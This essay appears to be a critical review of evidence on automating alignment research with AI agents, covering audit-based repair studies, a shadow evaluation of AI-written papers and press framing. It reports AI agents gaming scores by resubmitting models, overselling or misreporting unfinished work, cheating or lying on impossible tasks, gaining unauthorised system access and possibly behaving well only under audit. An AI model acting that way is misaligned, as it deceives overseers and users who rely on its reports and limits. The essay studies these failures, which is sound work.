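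The most common form of cheating, resubmitting the same model, gives the agent another chance at a lucky score. Submitting a trivially different model does too, but it does not count as cheating. Removing the flagged methods therefore does not remove the advantage of picking the best of 150 scores.

The 2.4% also counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. To estimate how much it missed, someone would have to plant known cases among the transcripts, as in the experiments on planted flaws. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an AI researcher more intent on its score could tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

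### The production test

The team also tried to repair a commercial model, an attempt that had gone badly in the April study. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved before most of its alignment training. This resembles the plan to have each generation of AI align a more capable successor, but the gap in capability was small. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

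Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's Petri score and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

Although these figures are close, the agent in the production test was optimising the Petri score itself. Petri therefore could not be used to check whether a method had merely adapted to its benchmarks, as it could in the experiments on small models.

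| Measure | Small models, one failure at a time | Early Opus 4.8 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | The agents optimised them | Not used |
| Hidden benchmark | Tested the leading methods, then helped choose one | None reported |
| Petri | Independent test | The agent optimised it |

Petri tests models through conversations rather than fixed questions, so a model could not do well just by memorising answers. But the training data could still teach a model which tactics Petri's auditor tends to use and which behaviours its judge tends to mark down. The released model may have had less opportunity to adapt to the audit, since Anthropic also trained it for many other purposes.

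The paper's appendix shows how strong this pressure can be. Twelve agents spent a week optimising Petri scores on each of two larger open models. The team rejected any version that refused more harmless requests than before, produced babble, showed more signs of recognising the test, or became significantly worse in any of ten areas. On the smaller model, GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring version scored 48.0 on a combined measure of improvement but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. On the other model, every version that outscored the best accepted version also refused too many harmless requests.

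Both winners only just passed the check for needless refusals. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more needless refusals, the GLM winner scored 1.047 and the original model 1.011. The difference is tiny, and the winner passed because the lower end of its confidence interval just touched the limit. But agents had to pass the check to win, so they were optimising for it as well as for the score, and after hundreds of attempts the winner is likely to be a version that was somewhat lucky on both.

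It is also unclear which ten areas the production test covered. In the main text, Chen and colleagues say that the audit covered all ten failures in the study, but the appendix they cite lists a different set. That list includes deception and sycophancy, but replaces power seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection with areas such as self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance. If the production test used the appendix's list, the 65% is not direct evidence about power seeking.

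Another limitation listed in the paper is that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The 72% was measured on a finished model, but an early checkpoint would normally receive a lot more training before release, which could undo some of the repair.

The production test is good evidence that an agent can find a small dataset that greatly improves a strong model's behaviour in a known audit, but much weaker evidence that the resulting model is nearly as safe as the released one. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) also cautions that the score covers only the areas the team measured and does not show that the agent reproduced the whole safety process. Anthropic could learn more by testing both models with an audit that Sonnet 5 had never optimised for, using a different auditor,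 a different judge and some failures not on the list.

### From a score to behaviour in deployment

Comparing benchmark scores before and after a repair can show whether the repair helped in the situations the benchmark covers. The scores can predict behaviour in deployment only if those situations resemble real use and the benchmark's criteria are right.

The team checked the criteria by hand, reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark. This would probably reveal a badly broken benchmark but could easily miss a smaller problem. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no wrong label about 28% of the time. Some benchmarks also use an AI judge. In the Petri audits of the small models, the auditor, the judge and the agents whose methods they tested were all Claude models, so they might all overlook the same kind of bad behaviour.

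Even with perfect criteria, an audit can miss rare failures. Each audit of the larger open models consisted of 548 conversations. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, an audit of that size would miss it about 95% of the time. In a million similar conversations a day, the model would fail about 100 times. Other failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that this could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

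Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to measure. Chen and colleagues cite incidents from the summer of 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, neither of which is among the study's ten categories. The company had described both tendencies before, so agents may have no score to improve even when a failure is known. A German trade article, *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, objects that success in ten defined areas does not show that a model is robust outside them.

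All these scores could also be misleading if the model notices it is being tested. The team checked for this when Petri was the target, using a scale on which 1 means no sign of awareness and 10 means the model says unprompted that it is being tested. The two open models scored 1.000 and 1.002 before training. This check would catch a repair that made a model talk about being tested, but a model that noticed and kept quiet would also score 1. If agents try hundreds of repairs and keep whichever does best in the audit, they could, without anyone intending it, select one that makes the model behave well only in conversations that resemble the audit.

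Chen and colleagues propose turning each new failure into a realistic test that the model would find hard to recognise as a test. They also suggest training a system to predict the next model's failures from the records of earlier generations. Those records would provide known answers, because developers have already seen how the later models misbehaved. But they would leave out failures that nobody noticed, as any record of natural flaws does.

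## Attempts at tasks with no answer key

When research has no labels, planted flaws or benchmarks to score it against, an expert has to read the result and decide whether it is good. There is far less evidence about how AI systems do on this kind of work, and much of it comes from a few people's judgement.

### Two unpublished research questions

Earlier attempts to have experts grade open-ended AI research mostly relied on conference reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attempts. One of three workshop submissions from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold. The company behind another system, Zochi, reported that a major language-technology conference had accepted the system's paper, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak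 evidence, because a developer can easily submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes.

They tried a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave each team's central question to an AI agent, which could not look up the answer. Each team, which had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

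One question was about language models' personas, or stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether changing a model's weights could control separate traits, and whether those traits affected a behaviour the agent had not trained the model on. The other question was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly.

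Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate budget for GPUs, and access to the web. They did all the engineering, including repairing crashed GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction on this had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

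The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agent working on tabular data had tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". David Africa, who worked on the persona paper, complained that the agent had hand-picked its traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, and measured them in a way that might be circular. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted how many of the trait's typical words the model used.

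Africa and Nguyen both thought the agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and wrote a paper about those failed approaches. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget.

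The agents also had plenty of warning from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they should have started again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

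This fits Leike's view that judging research is easier than producing it, since the AI reviewer recognised problems that the agents could not fix. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reviewer can distinguish good papers from bad ones or would reject any paper.

### How much two rejections can establish

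Two failures are very little evidence about a success rate. An agent that produced an acceptable paper 78% of the time would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent would get at least a weak acceptance. At that rate, two rejections would happen about half the time, so the count alone should hardly have changed their minds.

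Kirgis and colleagues reran the tabular question with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software. The new agent spent most of its budget testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing, and ran out of money in just over two days. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data. But like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. Because the two models come from different developers, this shared weakness is harder to dismiss as a fault in one of them.

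The graders were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a formal review. He may well have been right, but an answer can miss the point of someone else's paper and still be good. Some of the researchers who ran the study are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They disclose this and have released the reviews so that other experts can disagree.

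A more serious limitation is that nobody gave human researchers the same questions and the same six days. The original authors took months. The study shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but a capable human team might have too in six days.

Only the persona question was about AI safety, and one of its results shows how hard such findings are to interpret. Researchers already knew that training a model on narrow harmful behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. When the agent trained models only on the style of such behaviour, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Africa listed this among the paper's strengths because it was unexpected. He also suspected that the agent failed to produce harmful behaviour largely because its datasets were small and home-made. The agent's AI reviewer thought the result was close to true by definition. Somebody writing a safety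 assessment would have to decide whether the result was a surprising discovery, a consequence of poor data, or trivial, and that decision matters much more than whether the code ran.

The two questions were both difficult and hard to check, so it is unclear which property made the agents fail. Difficulty alone can cause failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, includes a test made from 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The task is to explain what went wrong. OpenAI's staff already know the answers, but the best of the three models tested solved only 5.8%. On another test, built from real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%.

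If the agents in the shadow evaluation failed mainly because research is difficult, stronger models will probably do better soon. If they failed because developers have no reliable way to reward good research judgement, a stronger model might write a more convincing version of the same paper. Repeating the study with newer models would help distinguish these explanations, provided the graders could still tell a better paper from one that is only more persuasive.

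### Work that only looks finished

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes a much worse experience in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research. He found that models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, on tasks other than ordinary software engineering, and where a program could not easily check the result.

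In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

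That pattern recurred when a model built a dataset of questions meant to take several steps to answer, but each question's text gave away one of the steps. The model presented a neatly formatted sample without comment, then noticed the flaw immediately when Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues. Another model merged several attempts at improving a score and didn't make clear that one of them involved blatant cheating, although it knew. Users can often get an honest answer by asking the right question, but they have to suspect the problem first.

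Separate AI reviewers helped, though they sometimes believed misleading write-ups. Runs with cheating could look better while accomplishing less, so the reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to progress. Greenblatt estimates that he resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another by using prompts and checks designed for it. He thinks a general-purpose fix would have worked less well.

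His account is detailed, but it rests mainly on his own use of two models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, along with other people's impressions. He acknowledges that he uses AI in ways that make these faults more common, often leaving groups of agents to work alone on tasks near the limit of their ability. In many cases, he can't tell whether a model was misaligned or just made a mistake. The shadow evaluation supports part of his account, since one of its agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The evaluation's agents were more honest than those he describes, perhaps because they could submit a negative result without failing the task and were told to double-check their helpers.

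In related tests, developers have given models tasks that cannot be completed honestly. These tests do have an answer key, because any claim of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about completing one in 29% of samples.

The 29% comes from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published it in the system card. The figure was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, both earlier models, so GPT-5.5 lied most often of the three. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on all of Apollo's other tests of whether a model secretly misleads people. The 29% alone therefore gives too bleak a picture of the model, but it measures the failure that matters most when people delegate research.

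Opus 4.7's rate was 45% without any special instruction and 12.5% when Anthropic told the model not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, gives the corresponding rates as 45% and 37.5% for Opus 4.6, and 37.5% and 20% for Claude Mythos Preview. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts in each condition. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts and could easily be luck, but the drop for Opus 4.7, from 18 attempts to five, is too large to be luck.

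The drop is encouraging, but in this setting the developer knows what cheating looks like. Greenblatt also found that defining cheating explicitly reduced the worst cases, while milder exaggeration persisted. An instruction not to overstate a finding's importance is harder to follow than a ban on defined cheating, and much harder to enforce. The impossible tasks therefore confirm that models sometimes misrepresent failure, but they don't show how often this happens in work where success is a matter of opinion.

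In another test, which is closer to everyday use, OpenAI took real coding sessions by its staff and had GPT-5.5 continue them in a simulated environment. The model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. For example, it more often acted as though existing work was its own, and more often ignored limits on which changes it could make.

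The reports on newer models are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Greenblatt would probably not find this very reassuring, because Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led him to expect much better behaviour than he saw. He attributes the difference partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic tuning its models to its own measures, and he suspects that commercial incentives may also play a part.

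In April 2026, he estimated a chance of about 70% that many of these faults would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as demanding for future models as his were for the models he used. He thought similar faults were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. The first prediction should be fairly easy to check. The second may be harder, because a model that had stopped overselling its work could look much the same as one that had become better at overselling it.

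### Hard fuzzy tasks at Anthropic

Leike's evidence comes from inside Anthropic and is mixed. In *Alignment is not solved*, he admits that the company doesn't really know why its methods made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. Many methods of AI-assisted supervision give a judge more reasoning to consider, such as arguments for and against an answer. These methods would add little on questions that people settle by quick impression.

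If this guess is right, the poor results are weaker evidence about alignment research than they seem. People can easily label which of two jokes is funnier, but a long argument is unlikely to improve the labels. Careful argument probably helps more in deciding what an experiment on one model implies about the next, a question for which there are no labels. The methods might therefore work on research questions like this even though they failed on questions like the one about jokes. This explanation is also convenient for the people who developed the methods, and Leike presents no evidence for it beyond the poor results themselves.

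However, Leike also reports that Claude passes the alignment team's brainstorming interview and does most of the team's transcript reading. The interview is more relevant here because human experts use it to judge research ideas that have no answer key. But Leike's essay doesn't give the questions, marking criteria, number of graders or proportion of human candidates who pass.

The agents in the shadow evaluation might well have passed such an interview too. Their opening ideas impressed the experts, but they failed later, when they had to notice that a project was going badly and think of something better. An employer can reasonably hope that a person who has good ideas in an interview will also know when to abandon one, because the two abilities often go together in people. These agents had only the first, so an employer may learn less from an AI's pass than from a human applicant's.

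A person can check an AI's reading of a single transcript by reading the same transcript. A summary of thousands is harder to check, and the auditing agent in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues mostly missed the sabotage when summarizing. Leike gives no figure for how much Claude misses, so his report mainly shows that the team finds Claude's reading useful enough to rely on.

### Why expert grading is slow and small

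None of this tests AI on conceptual alignment questions, which people settle mainly by thinking. Experiments could largely answer both questions in the shadow evaluation. Greenblatt reports that models "barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks, but that is an impression, and Anthropic has not published marks for its interview. A proper test would need several experts to grade the same answers independently, so that readers could see how often the experts agreed. The shadow evaluation had one review from each original team, so agreement cannot be measured.

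Reviewers often disagree even on ordinary papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again.

Suppose, for illustration, that every paper really does deserve either acceptance or rejection, and that the committees make independent mistakes at the same rate in both directions. Each committee would then be wrong about 15% of the time, since 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 is roughly a quarter. If 10% of an AI's papers deserved acceptance, a committee like this would accept

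0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%

of them. The measured success rate would be more than twice the true one, and most of the accepted papers would be bad. Experts who know the exact question should make fewer mistakes than this, but there are far fewer of them. On conceptual questions, where experts disagree about which existing work is good, even they might do no better.

A team would need to grade about 100 projects to estimate a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. At the budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, the model use alone could cost $300,000. They report that a careful review takes days, so assigning two reviewers to each project would take hundreds of days that the reviewers could spend on their own research. Scoring a hundred more predictions against stored labels takes almost no money or labor.

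Each question also works only for a limited time. It has to come from unpublished work, and once the paper appears, a new model can find the answer online or learn it in training. The need for secrecy makes the results harder to share too. One of the two original papers was still unpublished when the study came out, so the researchers withheld the agent's detailed logs and its paper on that question.

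The result is also harder to sum up in a headline than a percentage would be. The most useful product of the shadow evaluation is a pair of long, critical reviews, and readers need some knowledge of the subject to judge whether they are fair. Even the study's coauthors disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others blamed poor reasoning or a tendency to stick with an early conclusion.

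## Why these tasks were chosen, and how the results were announced

Testing the complaint that developers favour checkable tasks requires listing the demonstrations and recording where each known answer came from. The table below lists eleven. Each is an experiment, published by an AI developer between 2022 and 2026, in which an AI system did or assisted with work that alignment researchers do, such as supervising, auditing or interpreting a model. These criteria exclude the shadow evaluation, which outsiders ran, and Claude's pass in Anthropic's brainstorming interview, which Leike reported without details. The list is also incomplete and omits, for example, *A3*, which resembles the larger study of August 2026.

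In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of what activates individual neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. GPT-4 then used each description to predict how active the neuron would be on each piece of a text. The closer the prediction came to the neuron's real activity, the higher the description scored. The recorded activity served as an answer key even though nobody had planted anything in the neurons. OpenAI said in its announcement that most of the descriptions scored poorly.

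The last column records where the developer warned readers about a limit on what the result shows.

| Date | Developer | What the AI did | Source of ground truth | Natural or production case | Limit stated in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | Anthropic | Helped people answer exam and reading questions | Stored answers | None | Paper |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Described neurons | Recorded activity | GPT-2's own neurons | Announcement |
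| Dec 2023 | OpenAI | Supervised a stronger model | Stored labels | ChatGPT reward-model data | Announcement |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Reviewed code | Inserted bugs | ChatGPT's own bugs | Announcement |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Audited models | Planted goal and quirks | Claude 4 | Announcement |
| Aug 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Helped audit each other's models | None | Public models | Announcement |
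| 2026 | Anthropic | Audited 56 small variants of one model | Planted quirks | None | Paper |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Searched for saboteurs | Planted sabotage | None | Paper |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Invented weak-to-strong training methods | Withheld labels | Claude Sonnet 4 | Announcement |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Suggested the next step in a research session | Hindsight, judged by Claude | Real sessions | Announcement |
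| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Repaired alignment failures | Safety benchmarks | Early Claude Opus 4.8 | Announcement |

In nine of the eleven demonstrations, the experimenters scored the main result against an answer they already had, so the complaint about easily verified tasks fits this list. But eight also included a natural or production case, and every developer stated some limit. A critic therefore can't claim that developers try only the easy version or fail to disclose its limits.

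A better criticism is that the most impressive number tends to come from the cleaner case. OpenAI's weak-to-strong students recovered far more of the performance gap on language datasets than on ChatGPT's reward-model data, and contractors favoured CriticGPT's reviews more often on inserted bugs than on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The April 2026 agents nearly closed the gap on small models, but the method the team tried on a production model produced no clear gain. A reader who remembers only the better result in each pair will overrate the method.

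A hand-made list like this can't prove a general tendency among developers, because it covers only two companies and experiments with a striking number are easier to hear about. Even if these eleven were a random sample of all such demonstrations, nine out of eleven would be compatible with a true share of about 48% to 98%.

### Two demonstrations that break the pattern

The audits that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's public models had no answer key, so they produced no success rate. The other exception is more surprising because it produced a percentage for research judgement. It appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that speed up their own development. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment,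 the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work before the detour and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

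Anthropic notes that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because it deliberately picked moments when the person's choice could have been improved. The trend is more informative than either score, and a rise of 13 points over 129 cases is probably more than luck. The design is also clever, because it uses hindsight to grade choices that couldn't be graded at the time. But this works only if the session eventually revealed the mistake, so the test excludes detours that nobody noticed, which worry Bowkis and colleagues most. The sessions also concerned AI research in general rather than alignment.

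### The reasons the researchers give

In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had "deliberately" chosen a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because the agents could work towards a single objective measure of success. It added that most alignment problems are much less neat.

Anthropic also gave a more ambitious reason for choosing an easily verified problem. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use those methods to train the agents on tasks that are harder to verify, such as planning research projects. This is a much better reason for the choice than convenience.

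This argument depends on the methods working in new domains, and even the best one did much worse on coding than on maths. Checking whether the training had improved Claude's research plans would also be difficult in practice, because somebody would have to know which plans were good, and no stored labels exist for that.

Wen and colleagues also argue that agents should take the checkable tasks because every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour taken from vaguer, riskier ideas, which need human judgement most. This is a sensible division of labour, but it makes success on checkable tasks a reason to free researchers for those ideas, not to replace them.

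In August, Chen and colleagues gave three reasons for having agents repair alignment failures. First, the failures already had public benchmarks. Second, progress was held up because people had to propose each method, run the experiment and check that the repair worked elsewhere without damaging the model. Third, the work was comparatively safe to automate, because repairs can be judged with an objective benchmark, whereas hard-to-supervise tasks depend on fallible human judgment.

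The safety argument for choosing these tasks is the most interesting and the weakest. A benchmark does prevent an agent from winning by writing a persuasive report. But fallible people chose the benchmarks, and a mistake in one would affect every method the agents tried. Someone still has to judge what the score implies for a new model, too.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike listed areas of alignment research in which people have "succeeded at making progress measurable". PGR measures progress in scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), weak-to-strong generalisation, and unsupervised elicitation (drawing out a model's knowledge without labelled examples). Automated auditing does this for the alignment of commercial models, and automated red teaming does it for control (preventing a possibly misaligned model from doing damage). For other areas, he suggested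 writing a detailed marking scheme, letting agents optimise against it, and revising it until the agents find it hard to cheat.

Leike lists scalable oversight as a measurable area, but Chen and colleagues use it as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. Both descriptions are reasonable, because researchers can score an oversight method only on questions whose answers they know. People on both sides can therefore cite the same field, and it would help if they said whether they meant those questions or the ones that nobody can answer.

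### What happened to the failed production test

The failed test on Claude Sonnet 4 was probably the most important limitation of the April result, so the way the announcements covered it is a fair measure of how candid they were.

Wen and colleagues wrote in their summary that the agents had outperformed human researchers, and that this suggested automating "this kind of research is already practical". They noted near the start that most alignment research can't be graded by its outcome. They described the production test much later, in a short separate section.

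Anthropic's announcement, written for a wider audience, was the more cautious of the two. Anthropic described the failure among the main results, though not in the title or opening, and warned that the agents' methods "might not work elsewhere". It began its discussion of the implications by saying the result was "certainly not a sign" that AI models had become general-purpose alignment scientists.

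The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gave the failure the most prominence, as its full headline continues "and then the results vanished in production". The headline slightly overstates the failure, since the results on the small models still stood and the team had tried only one method on one production model. But a reader who saw only the headline would have learned the main limitation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, covered the study in his newsletter six days after the announcement (*Import AI 454*, 2026). He introduced the failure as "Doesn't generalize", although he ended by wondering about "an entire machine civilization". Both accounts repeated the announcement's probably mistaken claim that the team had tested the agents' best method.

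The caveat was easier to miss elsewhere. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) includes the 97% and the reward hacking but not the production test. Few general newspapers seem to have covered the April study.

In April, Anthropic had emphasised how tidy the problem was. By June, in *When AI builds itself*, it was calling the same work the first demonstration of Claude running "an open-ended research project end to end", though it mentioned that people had chosen the problem and the scoring. It also said that the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to production-scale models. Most readers would take this to mean that the method had partly worked, but the measured improvement was within the noise.

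Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*, a French article about the August study, changed the description of the April result again. Clubic wrote that Claude agents had solved an open safety problem with a "success rate" of 97%, and did not mention the production test in that passage. The 97% was a PGR, and a student with that PGR can still get a fifth of the answers wrong, as in the earlier example.

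### Caveats lost and kept in August

Instruction-following dropped after every winning repair in the August study, a different caveat that was easy to miss. Chen and colleagues discuss this drop in an appendix. They say in their summary that the methods worked while "largely preserving" general capability.

In the announcement, Anthropic dropped the qualifier and said that Claude had found fixes "without degrading capabilities". Further down, it warned that the fixes might have harmed abilities nobody had measured, but the team had measured instruction-following, and the score had fallen every time. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* then reported improvement "without degrading overall performance". The newspaper would probably have had to read the appendix to learn of the decline.

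Anthropic's announcement also made the repair of the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint sound more dramatic than the paper did. Chen and colleagues used 2,400 training examples, which the paper's main text compares with two published training procedures for open models that used about 300,000 and 1.4 million preference comparisons. The new dataset is therefore roughly 125 to 580 times smaller. Anthropic's announcement called the solution "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than the company's own production procedure, without defining efficiency. Clubic took this to mean 15,000 times fewer examples. Under any definition, the comparison is uneven, because the production procedure has to do far more than raise one audit score.

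Press coverage did include other caveats. Anthropic said that the contest with human researchers was not a direct comparison, and Diario TI explained why. Diario TI also said in its opening summary that the results applied only to benchmarks and automated audits. Clubic listed several of the study's limits and quoted outside sceptics, but it described the 20% of the deception gap that people closed as the effect of an ordinary human intervention. That figure was the average result of six written proposals, whose writers never saw a score.

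In much of the coverage, the framing had more influence than any single omission. TechCrunch headlined its article *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026). The Indian Express introduced the study as a sign of progress towards artificial general intelligence, and did not mention the dependence on good benchmarks until near the end. The researchers had tested neither self-improvement nor general intelligence, though Anthropic had encouraged the connection by opening its announcement with a reference to AI that "begins to build itself".

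### Practice, selection or publicity

Good experimental practice, a bias towards publishing successes, and a wish for good publicity would each explain why so many demonstrations use tasks with an answer key. These explanations are compatible because the first concerns which task researchers choose, the second whether the result is published, and the third what goes in the headline.

An example with invented numbers shows why the published record can't separate the first two. Suppose a company starts 20 projects on checkable tasks and 20 on fuzzy ones. Ten of the checkable projects and two of the fuzzy ones succeed, and the company publishes only its successes. Ten of its twelve publications, or 83%, would then use checkable tasks. Another company might publish everything but choose checkable tasks for 83% of its projects. An outsider would see the same share of checkable tasks in both cases,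 but the first company's record would omit 18 failures on fuzzy tasks, the kind that critics worry about.

There is a strong case that choosing these tasks was good practice. The researchers say openly that they chose them because they could measure success, and researchers with no AI product to sell, such as those at EleutherAI, make the same choice. The production tests also count in the developers' favour, because a team that wanted only easy wins would have had little reason to run them.

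There is also some direct evidence of selection. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike admits his team's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks. This is one of the most relevant results reported on whether AI can take over alignment research, but he gives it only a few sentences, with no experiments or figures. Wen and colleagues write that researchers "typically publish only final successful outcomes". They hope that automated researchers will help, because an agent's logs record every failed idea. They did publish a failed production test, though a failure seems easier to publish as one section of a successful paper than as a paper of its own.

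The evidence that publicity was a motive is weaker and concerns the wording more than the choice of task. If publicity were the main motive, one would expect the caveats to shrink as the audience grew. They did shrink with the capability check in August and the June account of the April study, but the April announcement was more candid than the paper's own summary. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June essay, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. He was talking about Anthropic's claims for AI-driven productivity, but his description would also fit these announcements fairly well.

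A register of projects would do the most to tell selection from good practice. Before starting, a team would record the task, the measure of success and any planned production test, and later report the outcome even if the project failed. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason. If the register showed that developers rarely attempted fuzzy tasks, the published record would reflect what they chose to study. If it showed many failed attempts, selection would be the better explanation, and Leike's few sentences suggest that there would be at least some. Companies that don't want competitors to see their plans could deposit the entries with an outside body and release them after a year or two.

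To test whether caveats were left out for publicity, someone could ask the researchers which caveats they consider important, before anyone knows which ones survived, and then check whether each appears in the paper's summary, the announcement and any later retelling. Random omissions would suggest haste or a lack of space. If the missing caveats are mostly those that make the result less impressive, while equally technical details survive, publicity would be the more likely reason. The cases above are too few to settle this.

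## What success on checkable tasks says about the rest

A success on a checkable task should raise a reader's confidence in the plan to automate alignment research only to the extent that the success was more likely if the plan will work than if it won't.

### How far one success should move a belief

Imagine a reader who is 50% confident that AI systems will handle the hard, uncheckable parts of alignment research well enough for the plan to work. A demonstration on a checkable task would succeed 95% of the time if they will, and 80% of the time if they won't. The figures are only illustrative, but there is a reason to make the 80% high. A system that writes good code and can try hundreds of ideas would do well on most checkable tasks even if its research judgement were poor. After a success, the reader's confidence should be

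(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%.

After a failure, it should be

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 20%.

So a success adds about four percentage points, while a failure takes away thirty.

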